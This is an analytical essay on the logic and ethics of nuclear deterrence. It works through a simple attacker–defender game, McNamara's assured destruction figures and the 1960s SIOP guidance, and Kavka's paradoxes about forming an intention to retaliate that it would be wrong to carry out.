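# The paradox of threatening nuclear retaliation that one would have no good reason to carry out

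## Why a threat to retaliate can be useful to make and pointless to carry out

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from doing something by making them expect to suffer for it. A deterrent threat is a declared readiness to harm them if they do it. Courts and schoolteachers rely on such threats every day. Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case because the threatened harm is the death of millions, and because governments have had no dependable way of stopping a large nuclear attack once it was on its way, though they could promise to retaliate.

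Whether retaliation would serve a purpose depends partly on its targets. Counterforce retaliation, which is aimed at weapons and military forces, might still protect someone by destroying missiles that the enemy has yet to fire. It is much harder to see whom countervalue retaliation, which is aimed at cities, people and industry, would protect. Yet the threat to cities was central to American planning in the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's standard of "assured destruction" measured the deterrent by the share of Soviet population and industry it could destroy.

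Either kind of reply needs weapons that survive the enemy's attack. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called this "a capability to strike second". A second strike is a nuclear attack launched after absorbing the enemy's. Wohlstetter thought his contemporaries took this capability far too much for granted. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that, even if the bombers were dispersed and in strong shelters, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

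Strategists of that period expected both superpowers to overcome the difficulty eventually. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes the condition they foresaw, mutual assured destruction, in which each side could devastate the other even after suffering a massive first strike. Neither could then defend itself, so both would have to rely on threats, and Powell sees a problem of credibility at the root of this arrangement. Credibility is the degree to which the target believes that the government making a threat would carry it out. The target has reason to doubt a threat that would bring about that government's own destruction if carried out.

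The question of whether to retaliate is, if anything, worse for a second strike against cities, because the destruction the threat was meant to prevent may already have happened. The threat has failed to deter the attack, and the threatener must now choose whether to kill tens of millions of people in a reply that may save no one.

### A game with two moves

Most of the difficulty appears in a simple game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses whether to strike. If it strikes, the defender chooses whether to retaliate, and the game ends.

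| What happens | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −100 | +10 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −160 | −100 |

The units are arbitrary. The attacker's +10 represents what it would gain by crippling a rival. The defender's further loss of 60 represents the foreign civilians its own missiles would kill, whose deaths this defender counts as a loss. The preferences are ordered as in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), a short paper on the philosopher David Gauthier. The attacker would like to attack without suffering retaliation, the defender wants above all to avoid an attack, and after an attack the defender would rather not retaliate.

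Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the start. The defender chooses last. After an attack, it gets −100 if it holds back and −160 if it retaliates, so it holds back. The attacker can predict this, so it expects +10 from attacking and 0 from doing nothing, and it attacks whatever the defender announced beforehand.

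Suppose the defender could make retaliation certain and let the attacker know it. The attacker would compare −100 with 0 and decide not to attack. The defender would keep its 0 and never have to retaliate. It does better by being the sort of player who would retaliate even though retaliating would leave it worse off. One way to become such a player is precommitment, a step taken in advance that makes a later choice hard or impossible to change, such as handing the decision to a machine.

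Without some such step, a theorist who wants to say that threats of mutual destruction kept the peace has a consistency problem. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, charges the classical literature with assuming that governments are rational while others are deterring them and irrational while they are doing the deterring. (Zagare reserves the word "credible" for threats that it would be rational to execute, a narrower sense than the one above. The two come apart as soon as the attacker is unsure.)

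And the attacker usually is unsure. Let it think that retaliation has probability *p*. Attacking then brings +10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Doing nothing brings the attacker 0, so attacking is better than doing nothing only if 10 − 110*p* is above zero, which requires *p* to be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. An attacker who sees a one in ten chance of retaliation should therefore not attack. The threshold is this low because the attacker could lose ten times what it could gain. If the prize were worth 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be one third.

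The defender needs only to leave a modest doubt about whether it would hold back, and doesn't have to convince anyone that it would probably retaliate. A bluff, meaning a threat made without the intention of carrying it out, may be enough. But a government with many officials, some of them indiscreet or in the enemy's pay, may be unable to keep a bluff secret. It may then have to form a real conditional intention, which is a settled intention to do something if a certain event occurs. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) gives the example of a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The man really has this intention, even though the neighbour never insults him again and he never acts on it.

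Suppose that an attack is certain unless the defender intends to retaliate, and that with this intention an attack still comes with probability *f*, in which case the defender does retaliate. The expected loss is 100 without the intention and 160*f* with it, so forming the intention is better whenever *f* is below 100/160, or 62.5 percent. On these figures, even a deterrent that failed half the time would be worth having, since the expected loss would be 80 instead of 100. Yet whenever deterrence failed, the defender would lose 60 more by retaliating, and the calculation that justified forming the intention would give it no reason to do so.

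### What is missing from the figures

The number *p* combines two different doubts, about the defender's will to retaliate and about its means. Wohlstetter listed what a retaliatory force must do besides survive: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that may have shelters. If the attacker thinks there is only an even chance of all this working, it must put the chance that the defender is willing to retaliate at 2/11, about 18 percent, for the overall chance of retaliation to reach 1/11.

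Scoring "no attack" as zero also assumes that waiting is safe for the attacker, which it may not be. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, used the same expected-payoff method to find how likely the Soviet leaders would have to think an American first strike before they would rather strike first. The same reasoning applies to the small game. If the attacker believes that waiting carries a one-in-five chance of suffering a strike worth −100, waiting is worth −20, and attacking now is the better choice until *p* reaches 30/110, about 27 percent. A defender can thus weaken its own deterrent by looking as if it might shoot first, even though its readiness to retaliate hasn't changed.

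Ellsberg also acknowledged that war could come even if the condition for deterrence held on paper. American estimates of Soviet preferences might be badly wrong, those preferences might shift, Soviet behaviour might be impulsive, or a subordinate might act without authority. The risk of accidents also affects how large a threat should be. In the game, a threat that works never has to be carried out, so there is no reason to stop short of the most horrible one available. But *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023), which takes up the economist Thomas Schelling's account of threats, points out that a threat may fail or the threatened action may happen by accident, so a sensible strategist looks for the smallest threat that will work.

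Real confrontations also don't end after two moves. Zagare works through a game with a third, in which a challenger who meets resistance must choose between fighting and backing down. If fighting is the worst outcome for both sides, the challenger will back down. The defender can foresee this and will resist, so a challenger who expects resistance will make no demand. Deterrence then succeeds although neither side would want to fight. This game seems a better model of a quarrel over territory than of a surprise attack on cities, where the opening move does most of the damage, but it is a reason not to read too much into the two-move game. The two-move game is also played only once, so there are no later opponents to impress.

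The game leaves out the defender's uncertainty, the omission that has most divided philosophers. In the game, the defender can compare −100 for holding back with −160 for retaliating and see that retaliation is useless. The philosopher David Lewis (1984) argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that no actual commander could make that comparison. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them had been. He would know much less about how many of his people would live, where the wind was carrying the fallout, or whether the enemy had done all the damage it could. A counterattack might destroy missiles still in their silos or shock the enemy into stopping, but it might also provoke a further attack. Suppose that retaliating leaves the defender at −160 if it achieves nothing but at −60 if it ends the war early. Retaliating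 is then better than holding back, at −100, whenever the chance of ending the war is above 60 percent, but nobody could tell whether it was.

Lewis seems right about the ignorance, but his further claim is easier to challenge. Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny had objected that, whatever a government might do after a limited attack, it surely intends to answer an all-out salvo against cities with one of its own, and that such an answer could only be vengeance. Lewis agreed that it would be vengeance, but replied that a commander could not tell that a salvo was all-out, and that he hoped and believed American officers had no intention of sending a useless salvo back. He conceded that the American war plan contained "massive attack options", but warned against inferring intentions from plans. That may be fair, but his argument still depends heavily on a hope about what a few people in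 silos and submarines intend.

### Belief, rationality and permissibility

Much of the literature is hard to follow because it does not separate three questions: whether the target believes the threat, whether making it or carrying it out is rational, and whether either is morally permissible.

Steven Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, joins the first two arguments in what he calls the rationality paradox. Threatening nuclear retaliation seems rational, although carrying it out would not be. But in nuclear deterrence, a threat that would not be rational to carry out is not rational to make either, because an opponent who knows that the defender has no reason to carry it out will not believe it. The policy is therefore both rational and not rational. The argument is weakest in its assumption, which Lee takes to be characteristic of nuclear deterrence, that the opponent would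 see the lack of a reason. With a threshold of 1/11, the opponent would have to be more than 90 percent confident that the defender had no reason to retaliate, and would have to trust the defender to act on that just after being attacked.

Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a small country that keeps out a larger neighbour by being disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Acquiring this disposition serves the country's aims but acting on it would not, so we need to ask separately whether each is rational.

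Lee observes that the paradox can be restated in moral terms: threatening to retaliate is permissible, retaliating is impermissible, and yet whatever it is impermissible to do it is also impermissible to threaten. But a moral verdict need not follow the rational one. The two coincide, Lewis notes, for a defender whose aims are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them badly. The defender in the game is close to this, since its payoffs include the foreign dead. However, the payoffs do not reflect the view that deliberately killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences. If retaliation would save more lives than it took, so that −160 became −90, carrying out the threat would be the rational choice, but someone who holds that view would still consider it murder.

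Suppose that a real intention to retaliate is the best way to prevent an attack, and that retaliating would do only harm. Kenny holds that it is wrong to form the intention because it would be wrong to act on it. His *The Logic of Deterrence* is directed at people who reject all-out nuclear war but still want to keep the weapons, including both those who think certain uses would be legitimate and those who think none would. Gauthier argued instead that carrying out the threat is rational if it was rational to form the intention. Kavka and Lewis hold that it is right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. Lewis sees no contradiction in this, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. He also argues that the supposed situation never occurs in reality. In his view, nobody could know that retaliation was useless, and an intention to strike back only if,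 and only so far as, it was right would be frightening enough to deter any enemy.

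## McNamara's assured destruction standard

Lewis thought that the prospect of even a restrained reply would be enough to deter any enemy. Pentagon officials in the 1960s needed a more exact definition of "enough" because they had to decide how many missiles and bombers to buy. McNamara defined it as the ability to destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and industry in a second strike.

In an early set of force recommendations, now in the National Security Archive at George Washington University, McNamara proposed to answer an attack by striking Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, while holding in reserve the weapons that could destroy Soviet cities. In *Assured Destruction*, Freedman and Michaels (2019) write that he moved abruptly in 1963 from avoiding cities to threatening them. In their account, talk of limiting the damage of a war was confusing the deterrent message.

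### The figures and their dates

The best-known version of the standard comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a secret memorandum from McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter. But he wrote that it seemed reasonable to assume the Soviet Union would be finished as a national society if it lost 25 percent of its population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity. He called this "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation" and concluded that it should deter.

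McNamara wrote this in December 1964, though some accounts say November 1962. The memorandum concerns forces for fiscal years 1966 to 1970, and the Archive's catalogue dates it to 3 December 1964. His November 1962 paper was a different one, on forces for fiscal years 1964 to 1968. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints the Joint Chiefs' objections to that earlier paper. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft of 1 November, McNamara reminded Johnson that he had set out the need for an assured destruction capability the year before.

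The numbers don't quite agree even within the 1964 memorandum. McNamara's tables assumed a Soviet population of 240 million in 1970, a quarter of which is 60 million, not 55 million. Later statements of the standard moved further:

| Source | Population | Industry | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of December 1964 | 25% | over two-thirds | Loss that would end the Soviet Union as a national society |
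| Enthoven and Smith's account | 20–25% | 50% | Capability that officials decided would be sufficient |
| McNamara's speech of September 1967 | over one-third | 50% | Effect of 400 delivered weapons |

Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which probably produced the estimates. They described the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public, as quoted in another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian.

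The 1967 figures describe a capability rather than a tougher requirement. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would do the damage in those figures. His memorandum three years earlier had estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 28 percent of the population and destroy 74 percent of industry. The weapons in the speech averaged more than a megaton each, which may explain some of the higher death toll. It cannot explain the lower industrial share, for which McNamara may have used the round figure of one half that officials had already accepted.

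### Diminishing returns

The reasoning behind the percentages began with where Soviet people and factories were. According to the 1964 memorandum, the ten largest cities held about 8 percent of the population and a quarter of industrial capacity. The hundred largest held 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industrial capacity, and the next hundred added only 6 and 9 percentage points. After the first weapons hit the large cities, later ones would therefore fall on smaller and smaller towns.

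The Department of Defense memorandum calculated how many people different numbers of warheads would kill, assuming one-megaton warheads, targets chosen to maximise deaths, and limited Soviet fallout shelters. The last column below shows the additional deaths per additional warhead, compared with the row above.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
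|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Any warheads delivered beyond the first 850 or so would hit places with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy only another three percent of Soviet industry. McNamara concluded that a force able to deliver several hundred warheads after a Soviet first strike could do most of the damage that a force of any size could do to Soviet cities.

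The table shows no point at which a society stops being viable, since deaths keep rising at every step, though more slowly. Killing a quarter of the population takes somewhere between 200 and 400 warheads, the range in which industrial damage is leveling off. A quarter is also roughly the share of the population that McNamara's staff found in the 150 largest Soviet cities, along with two-thirds of industry. The standard seems to have depended at least as much on the distribution of Soviet cities and the cost of extra warheads as on any theory of what the Soviets feared.

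### A test for buying weapons

The standard was most useful in arguments about spending. McNamara calculated that the missiles already authorised, if all were aimed at population centres, could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of Soviet industry even after a first strike against the United States. Adding the bombers, with about 600 more weapons, would raise the deaths by 10 to 15 million and the industrial damage by one or two percentage points. He also compared the cost of different ways of attacking the same 150 cities. Against existing Soviet defences, 540 Minuteman missiles could do it for $2.6 billion over five years, while the new bomber the Air Force wanted would cost $6 billion or more.

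Other officials could use the same reasoning. In his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon drew on a November 1963 draft by McNamara to question whether the country needed more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved. He proposed changes that would cut $571 million from the 1965 budget. By late 1965 the services were asking for $50.5 billion for strategic forces over five years, while McNamara was recommending $27.3 billion.

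A rule of this kind has to be agreed on and has to set a limit, but it does not have to describe anyone's psychology accurately. In his 1965 Department of Defense draft, McNamara told Johnson that they "cannot and need not" state precisely how much destruction would deter, and in the same sentence that the necessary level must be provided whatever it cost. This makes more sense as a budget rule than as a claim about Soviet leaders, since nobody can guarantee an amount that nobody can specify. Under that rule, the assured destruction force took priority, and anything further had to be justified by the American lives it might save.

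McNamara gave no evidence with these figures about what Soviet leaders feared losing or hoped to gain, which he would have needed to show that 25 percent would deter them and 15 percent would not. He applied the same standard to the Soviet Union in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on Nike-X, a proposed missile defence, where he assumed that Moscow had "essentially the same requirement" for a deterrent. He argued that if American defences took that deterrent away, the Soviets would build more missiles until they had it back, and the United States would be no safer. This was a sensible warning about an arms race, but it depended on the assumption that Soviet leaders planned the way American ones did.

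The small game between attacker and defender suggests why the exact percentage in McNamara's standard may not have mattered much. An attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 100 was deterred by anything above a 9 percent chance of retaliation. Halving the punishment would raise the necessary chance to about 17 percent, and doubling it would lower the chance to about 5 percent. Extra destruction can make up for weak credibility, but here too the returns diminish. Another few hundred warheads would have done little to deter an attacker who was nearly certain that no reply would come.

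### The war plan

Military planners worked on a much larger scale than the 400 warheads in McNamara's argument. The government has never declassified any version of their plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The closest substitute is the Joint Staff's *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (Taylor, 1964). General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, circulated it in June 1964, six months before the "intolerable punishment" memorandum.

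The guidance divided targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and urban and industrial centres, and set out five options for attacking them. Options I and II were for pre-emptive American strikes on warning of a Soviet attack. Options III, IV and V were for retaliation. Only Option V included cities in the opening attack, with the aim of destroying the enemy's "will and ability" to wage war and removing it from the ranks of the major industrial powers. The other four options held back strikes on cities, though these could follow later.

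The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) emphasises a 95 percent damage requirement for the top-priority nuclear targets. This figure is the probability of damaging an installation, not the share of a population killed. The original guidance set a general goal of 90 percent and made 95 percent a ceiling, rather than a requirement, for the combined probability at any one aiming point, "except for those targets of highest priority". Under either reading, planners would have to assign several weapons to one target, and the Joint Staff doubted whether this was an economical use of them. McNamara's analysts had made the same complaint about aiming more warheads at ever smaller towns.

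For cities, the guidance called for enough force to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest cities of the Soviet bloc and China. The Joint Staff noted that this would destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society". China was harder, because 84 percent of its 709 million people lived in the countryside. The staff said that killing 30 percent of the population, or 212.7 million people, would take "an exorbitant weight of effort", and returns diminished quickly after the 30 largest cities. It therefore tried a different criterion, 30 percent of the *urban* population and half of industrial capacity, and found that the existing plan would already leave China no longer a viable nation. On the staff's figures, this lowered the number of deaths that counted as destroying China by more than five-sixths, to about 34 million. The staff apparently made the change because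 the larger number was impractical.

The plan as a whole went far beyond the standard. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that SIOP-62, an earlier version of the plan, would also have killed an estimated 104 million people in China and 2.3 million in Poland. In 1969, even the smallest option in the SIOP, a pre-emptive strike on nuclear forces alone, assigned about 1,750 weapons to its targets, more than four times the number in McNamara's speech.

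### Evidence of what leaders would have done

A force standard shows what a government wants to be able to do, but it is compatible with almost any intention about doing it, including no intention at all. A government that was bluffing would need the same missiles and have to defend the same budget, because its threat would not be credible without the weapons.

Public declarations are even weaker evidence of whether a leader intends to retaliate, because the adversary is part of the audience. In San Francisco, McNamara said that a potential attacker must believe that the American will to retaliate is "in fact unwavering". A leader who privately meant to hold back would have said the same thing as one who fully meant to retaliate.

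McNamara's secret advice to Johnson is more informative, since he had no Soviet audience to impress. In the 1964 memorandum he wrote that once deterrence had failed, "by accident or miscalculation", the government would have to choose how to aim its forces to minimise damage to the United States, and that using every weapon to maximise damage to Soviet cities would not be the best use of them. This is close to an admission that he bought the force by a standard he would not want to follow when using it. It also gives retaliation the purpose of saving American lives.

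But the purpose depended on the Soviets holding some missiles back. McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die if the United States spent an extra $10 billion on shelters, defences and missiles for attacking Soviet forces. If the Soviets attacked American cities only after the United States had hit Soviet military targets, 82 million would die. If they attacked the cities at the outset, 118 million would die, only slightly fewer than the 120 million expected from spending half as much on shelters alone, because American missiles could destroy only what the Soviets had left. The question of retaliation is hardest in this second case, and the memorandum contains no clear answer to it.

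A war plan comes closer to intention, because officers train to carry it out and an order could start it within minutes. Even so, a president could have declined all five of the plan's options. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara was confident that he and the president could have improvised an attack without using the SIOP options. Lewis's warning against inferring intentions from plans is therefore partly justified here.

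The instructions codenamed "Furtherance", which Johnson approved in March 1964, make it harder to argue that the decision to retaliate was left open. If nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil in a surprise attack and nobody could reach the president or his successors, senior commanders could launch an all-out attack on the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc except Yugoslavia, including countries that had taken no part. Johnson did not remove the requirement to treat the bloc as one target until 1968. The instructions authorized retaliation but did not order it, so a commander could still have refused. But the president had decided in advance what others might do in his name after his death, when retaliation could no longer deter anything.

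Not everyone in the defense establishment found the policy clear. In April 1966 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked his staff to gather McNamara's scattered statements on the credibility of the deterrent and the "level of sufficiency" into one paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966).

### Targeting under the law of war

American doctrine no longer includes a declared threat to kill a set share of a population. The Pentagon's *Report on Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States*, which the Obama administration sent to Congress in June 2013, states that the United States will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects. It requires war plans to follow the law of armed conflict's principles of distinction, which forbids aiming at civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm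 to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. It also rejects a countervalue strategy and calls for substantial counterforce capabilities.

This rules out the plainest version of the failed threat, a strike on a city simply because it is full of people. It also seems to rule out retaliation that serves no military purpose, because there would be no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. It could still permit attacks on command posts, bases and arms factories in or near cities.

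Estimates from the 1960s show that the number of lives such a restriction would save depends heavily on the circumstances. The National Security Archive cites a projection that a surprise American strike on both military and urban targets would kill 70 million Soviets. A strike on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would still have killed 55 million, only about a fifth fewer. Ground bursts throw up fallout, and McNamara observed in 1964 that bombers attacking military targets would kill about as many people through fallout as by attacking the remaining cities.

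The difference was much larger for a second strike. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) gives projected Soviet deaths for a war that began with a Soviet attack and no warning for the West. The projections were 85 million deaths if the targets were urban and industrial, 65 million if they were mixed, and 21 million if they were only military. These estimates are for the arsenals of the 1960s, so they don't apply to a war today. They may also be too low even for their own time, because war planners then counted the effects of blast but not fire.

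The 1964 war plan already contained a milder form of the same restraint. Under its first, second and fourth options, planners were to limit incidental damage to cities where military aims allowed, and its list of priority targets left out control centres in major urban areas. The United States has since renounced the deliberate attack on civilians that Option V and the assured destruction standard both provided for. An adversary planning a first strike might not find this very reassuring, since it would still expect enormous losses.

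Other nuclear powers have kept the language of unacceptable damage but publish no percentages. The deterrence policy that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 requires Russian forces to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor under any conditions. In February 2020, Emmanuel Macron described the targets of such damage as an enemy state's political, economic and military nerve centres, which is narrower than a threat to its population but still allows strikes on its capital. British governments are deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale they would use their weapons. China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, so its declared policy allows only a second strike, and it does not say how large that strike would be.

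## Kavka's nation that must intend what it should not do

A government may threaten unacceptable damage without having decided whether it would inflict it, but the country described in Kavka's 1978 paper cannot leave the matter open. Kavka called it nation N and had in mind one of the two superpowers of the time. N regards the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against an attack by its rival, or against blackmail that would end with the rival dominating the world. It is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but fears that a leak or a spy would expose a bluff. It also accepts that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the rival obliterated it in a surprise attack.

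Kavka granted that retaliation would punish the leaders who had ordered the attack and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and set back recovery everywhere, and the added fallout might destroy the human race. N judges that the reasons against retaliating would clearly outweigh those in favor.

Kavka's name for this predicament is a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

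1. It probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened retaliation would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the retaliation would do less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

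The defender in the two-move game can meet these conditions. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 10 percent if the defender does not really intend to retaliate and 1 percent if it does. Without the intention, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10. With it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 160 = 1.6, of which 1 comes from the attack and 0.6 from the retaliation. Forming the intention therefore reduces the expected loss by 8.4 units. But if the attack comes, retaliating still adds 60 units of harm with no benefit.

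In his 1987 book, Kavka stopped requiring the two harms to be comparable. His new third condition required only that weighing the harms and probabilities substantially favour having the intention. This is probably the better test, but it allows some alarming threats. If retaliation would do 600 units of harm instead of 60, the intention would still reduce the expected loss, from 10 to 7.

### When consequences override other rules

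Kavka got from "this is the better gamble" to "this is right" by assuming that, when a very great deal is at stake, an agent should do the act with the best expected consequences, even if other moral considerations count against it. He restricted this assumption in three ways. It applies only when the agent is preventing harm rather than gaining benefits. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent does anything else. And the act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will end up doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

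Kavka added the last restriction to accommodate absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them. An absolutist can accept that N must never massacre civilians and still allow N to run a small risk of doing so. Kavka conceded that this would not satisfy someone who also absolutely forbids intending wrong acts or deliberately making oneself a worse person.

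The size of the risk depends on how long a period we consider. If the 1 percent in the example is the annual chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is about 40 percent. Forming the intention is still the most useful act, since without it an attack at some point would be almost certain. But a 40 percent chance of committing mass murder is not small, so an absolutist could accept Kavka's assumption and still deny that it applies to a country that plans to rely on deterrence for decades.

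### An intention that it is right to form

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form the intention to do something one knows would be wrong. In a special deterrent situation, the fourth condition makes retaliation wrong. The other three conditions, together with the assumption about consequences, make it right to form the intention to retaliate.

This contradicts what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." He thought that Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick all accepted it, at least implicitly, and that it seemed too obvious for philosophers to bother arguing for. We think a man who plans a murder is as bad as a murderer even if his victim dies of a heart attack first, and if he gives up the plan, we think he has corrected a fault. We also tend to treat an intention as the beginning of the act. All this seems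 to apply to conditional intentions too, so that a man who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult is no less at fault if the insult never comes.

Kavka replied that the principle judges an intention solely by the act intended. This is usually harmless, because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But some have what he called autonomous effects, which occur whether or not the agent acts. A deterrent intention changes what somebody else does and, if it succeeds, removes the occasion for acting on it. An agent can also want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out. N may have no desire to kill anyone, though it accepts some risk that it will.

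Several philosophers used examples to argue that a wicked conditional intention is not excused by the low chance of having to act on it. Douglas Lackey imagined someone who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he is unlikely to meet one. James Sterba described a gunman who intends to shoot you unless you hand over your money. In 1987 Kavka replied that neither intention prevents a grave injustice, and he changed the examples so that they would. In his version of the first, your family will massacre members of the minority if any of them ever approaches you, and only your real and known intention to spit will keep the minority away. In the second, you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an operation to save his child's life. Kavka thought the first intention permissible and the second no longer clearly wrong.

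The altered examples still differ from N's case, because N intends to do grave harm to innocent people and neither example involves both grave harm and innocent victims. The people who might be spat on are innocent but would suffer only slight harm, and the gunman's grave threat is against the thief.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, held that forming an intention already commits a person to action. As Kavka recounts, he compared two imaginary defences, each of which could deflect half of all incoming missiles. One can only send them back to their launch sites. The other can send them to any target chosen in advance, and its owner chooses the enemy's cities. If the enemy's missile bases are near its cities, both defences might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin accepted the first but rejected both the second and the ordinary intention to retaliate, because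 those two put civilians at risk as a means of preventing an attack.

Kavka conceded that the owner of the first system might be the better person, but denied that the owner of the second acts wrongly. He argued that if dynamite is about to explode in a room, the people inside may throw it out of the window, even though it could injure passers-by. This seems to miss part of Dworkin's point, because throwing the dynamite out would protect the people in the room just as well if the street were empty, whereas N's deterrent works because there are people in the cities.

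Dworkin also thought that anyone who makes such a threat must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit on the whole. This demand is hard to meet in the game, where the intention saves the defender 9 units of expected loss but exposes foreign civilians, who had faced no retaliation before, to an expected loss of 0.6. Kavka considered the demand too strict, because we quarantine infectious people and let people drive cars without showing that every patient or pedestrian benefits. But nuclear deterrence, unlike either practice, threatens to kill people and depends on fear.

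### An agent too good to form it

Suppose that N ought to form the intention. Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form it. Such an agent knows that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that did not treat these as conclusive reasons for itself would not be morally good, and one that did but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. So a rational and morally good agent cannot have the intention, and therefore cannot form it.

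Kavka thought that a good leader who vowed to retaliate would only be trying to intend to retaliate. Some exceptional people might be able to make themselves disposed to do something just by pledging to do it, but such a disposition would not be a rational intention, which has to rest on the agent's own view of the reasons for the act. The leader has excellent reasons for wanting to intend to retaliate, but no adequate reason to retaliate.

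A vengeful leader can form the intention easily because he wants to punish the attackers whatever the harm to others. The second paradox therefore contradicts the Right-Good Principle, the idea that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Of the two leaders, only the vengeful one can perform the right act, although the good one is neither ignorant nor mistaken.

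The good leader's only remaining option is to become more like the vengeful one. Kavka's third paradox is that it can be right for a rational and good agent to try to corrupt itself. In the game, the defender's payoff of −160 for retaliating includes −60 for the foreign dead. If the defender could stop caring about them and learn to relish revenge, it might come to rate retaliation at −90, which is better than the −100 for holding back. It would then sincerely intend to retaliate, though by its old values retaliation would still be worth −160.

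Strategists had already noticed that a defender can make a threat more believable by handing control to someone known to be vengeful or to an automatic machine. Kavka added that the defender could also hand control to his own future self. He imagined the leader entering a re-education programme in the hope of changing his values, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up other students' habits. The leader would knowingly risk becoming a deliberate killer, which Kavka distinguished from risking an accidental death, as someone does who drives too fast to get a sick person to hospital.

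The third paradox conflicts with the Virtue Preservation Principle, under which it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's moral virtue. Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of a justified sacrifice of integrity makes no sense, because someone justified in making it would be preserving his integrity. Kavka answered that this would be so only if doing wrong were the only way to lose one's virtue, but a person may also, for good reasons, start a process that later makes him worse.

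Kavka argued that a leader who thinks bluffing is a better bet than such a programme can do both, bluffing while he tries to change and continuing to bluff if he fails. He also pointed out that in many governments the officials who run the deterrent may already intend to retaliate. Their question is whether to give up that intention, and the same argument implies that doing so would be wrong. This version seems more troubling than the original because it does not depend on anyone's ability to remake his own character.

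Kavka compared three people. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds in corrupting himself, and a third sincerely tries to but fails. He suspected that we admire the third most, even though the third is the only one who fails at what he sets out to do.

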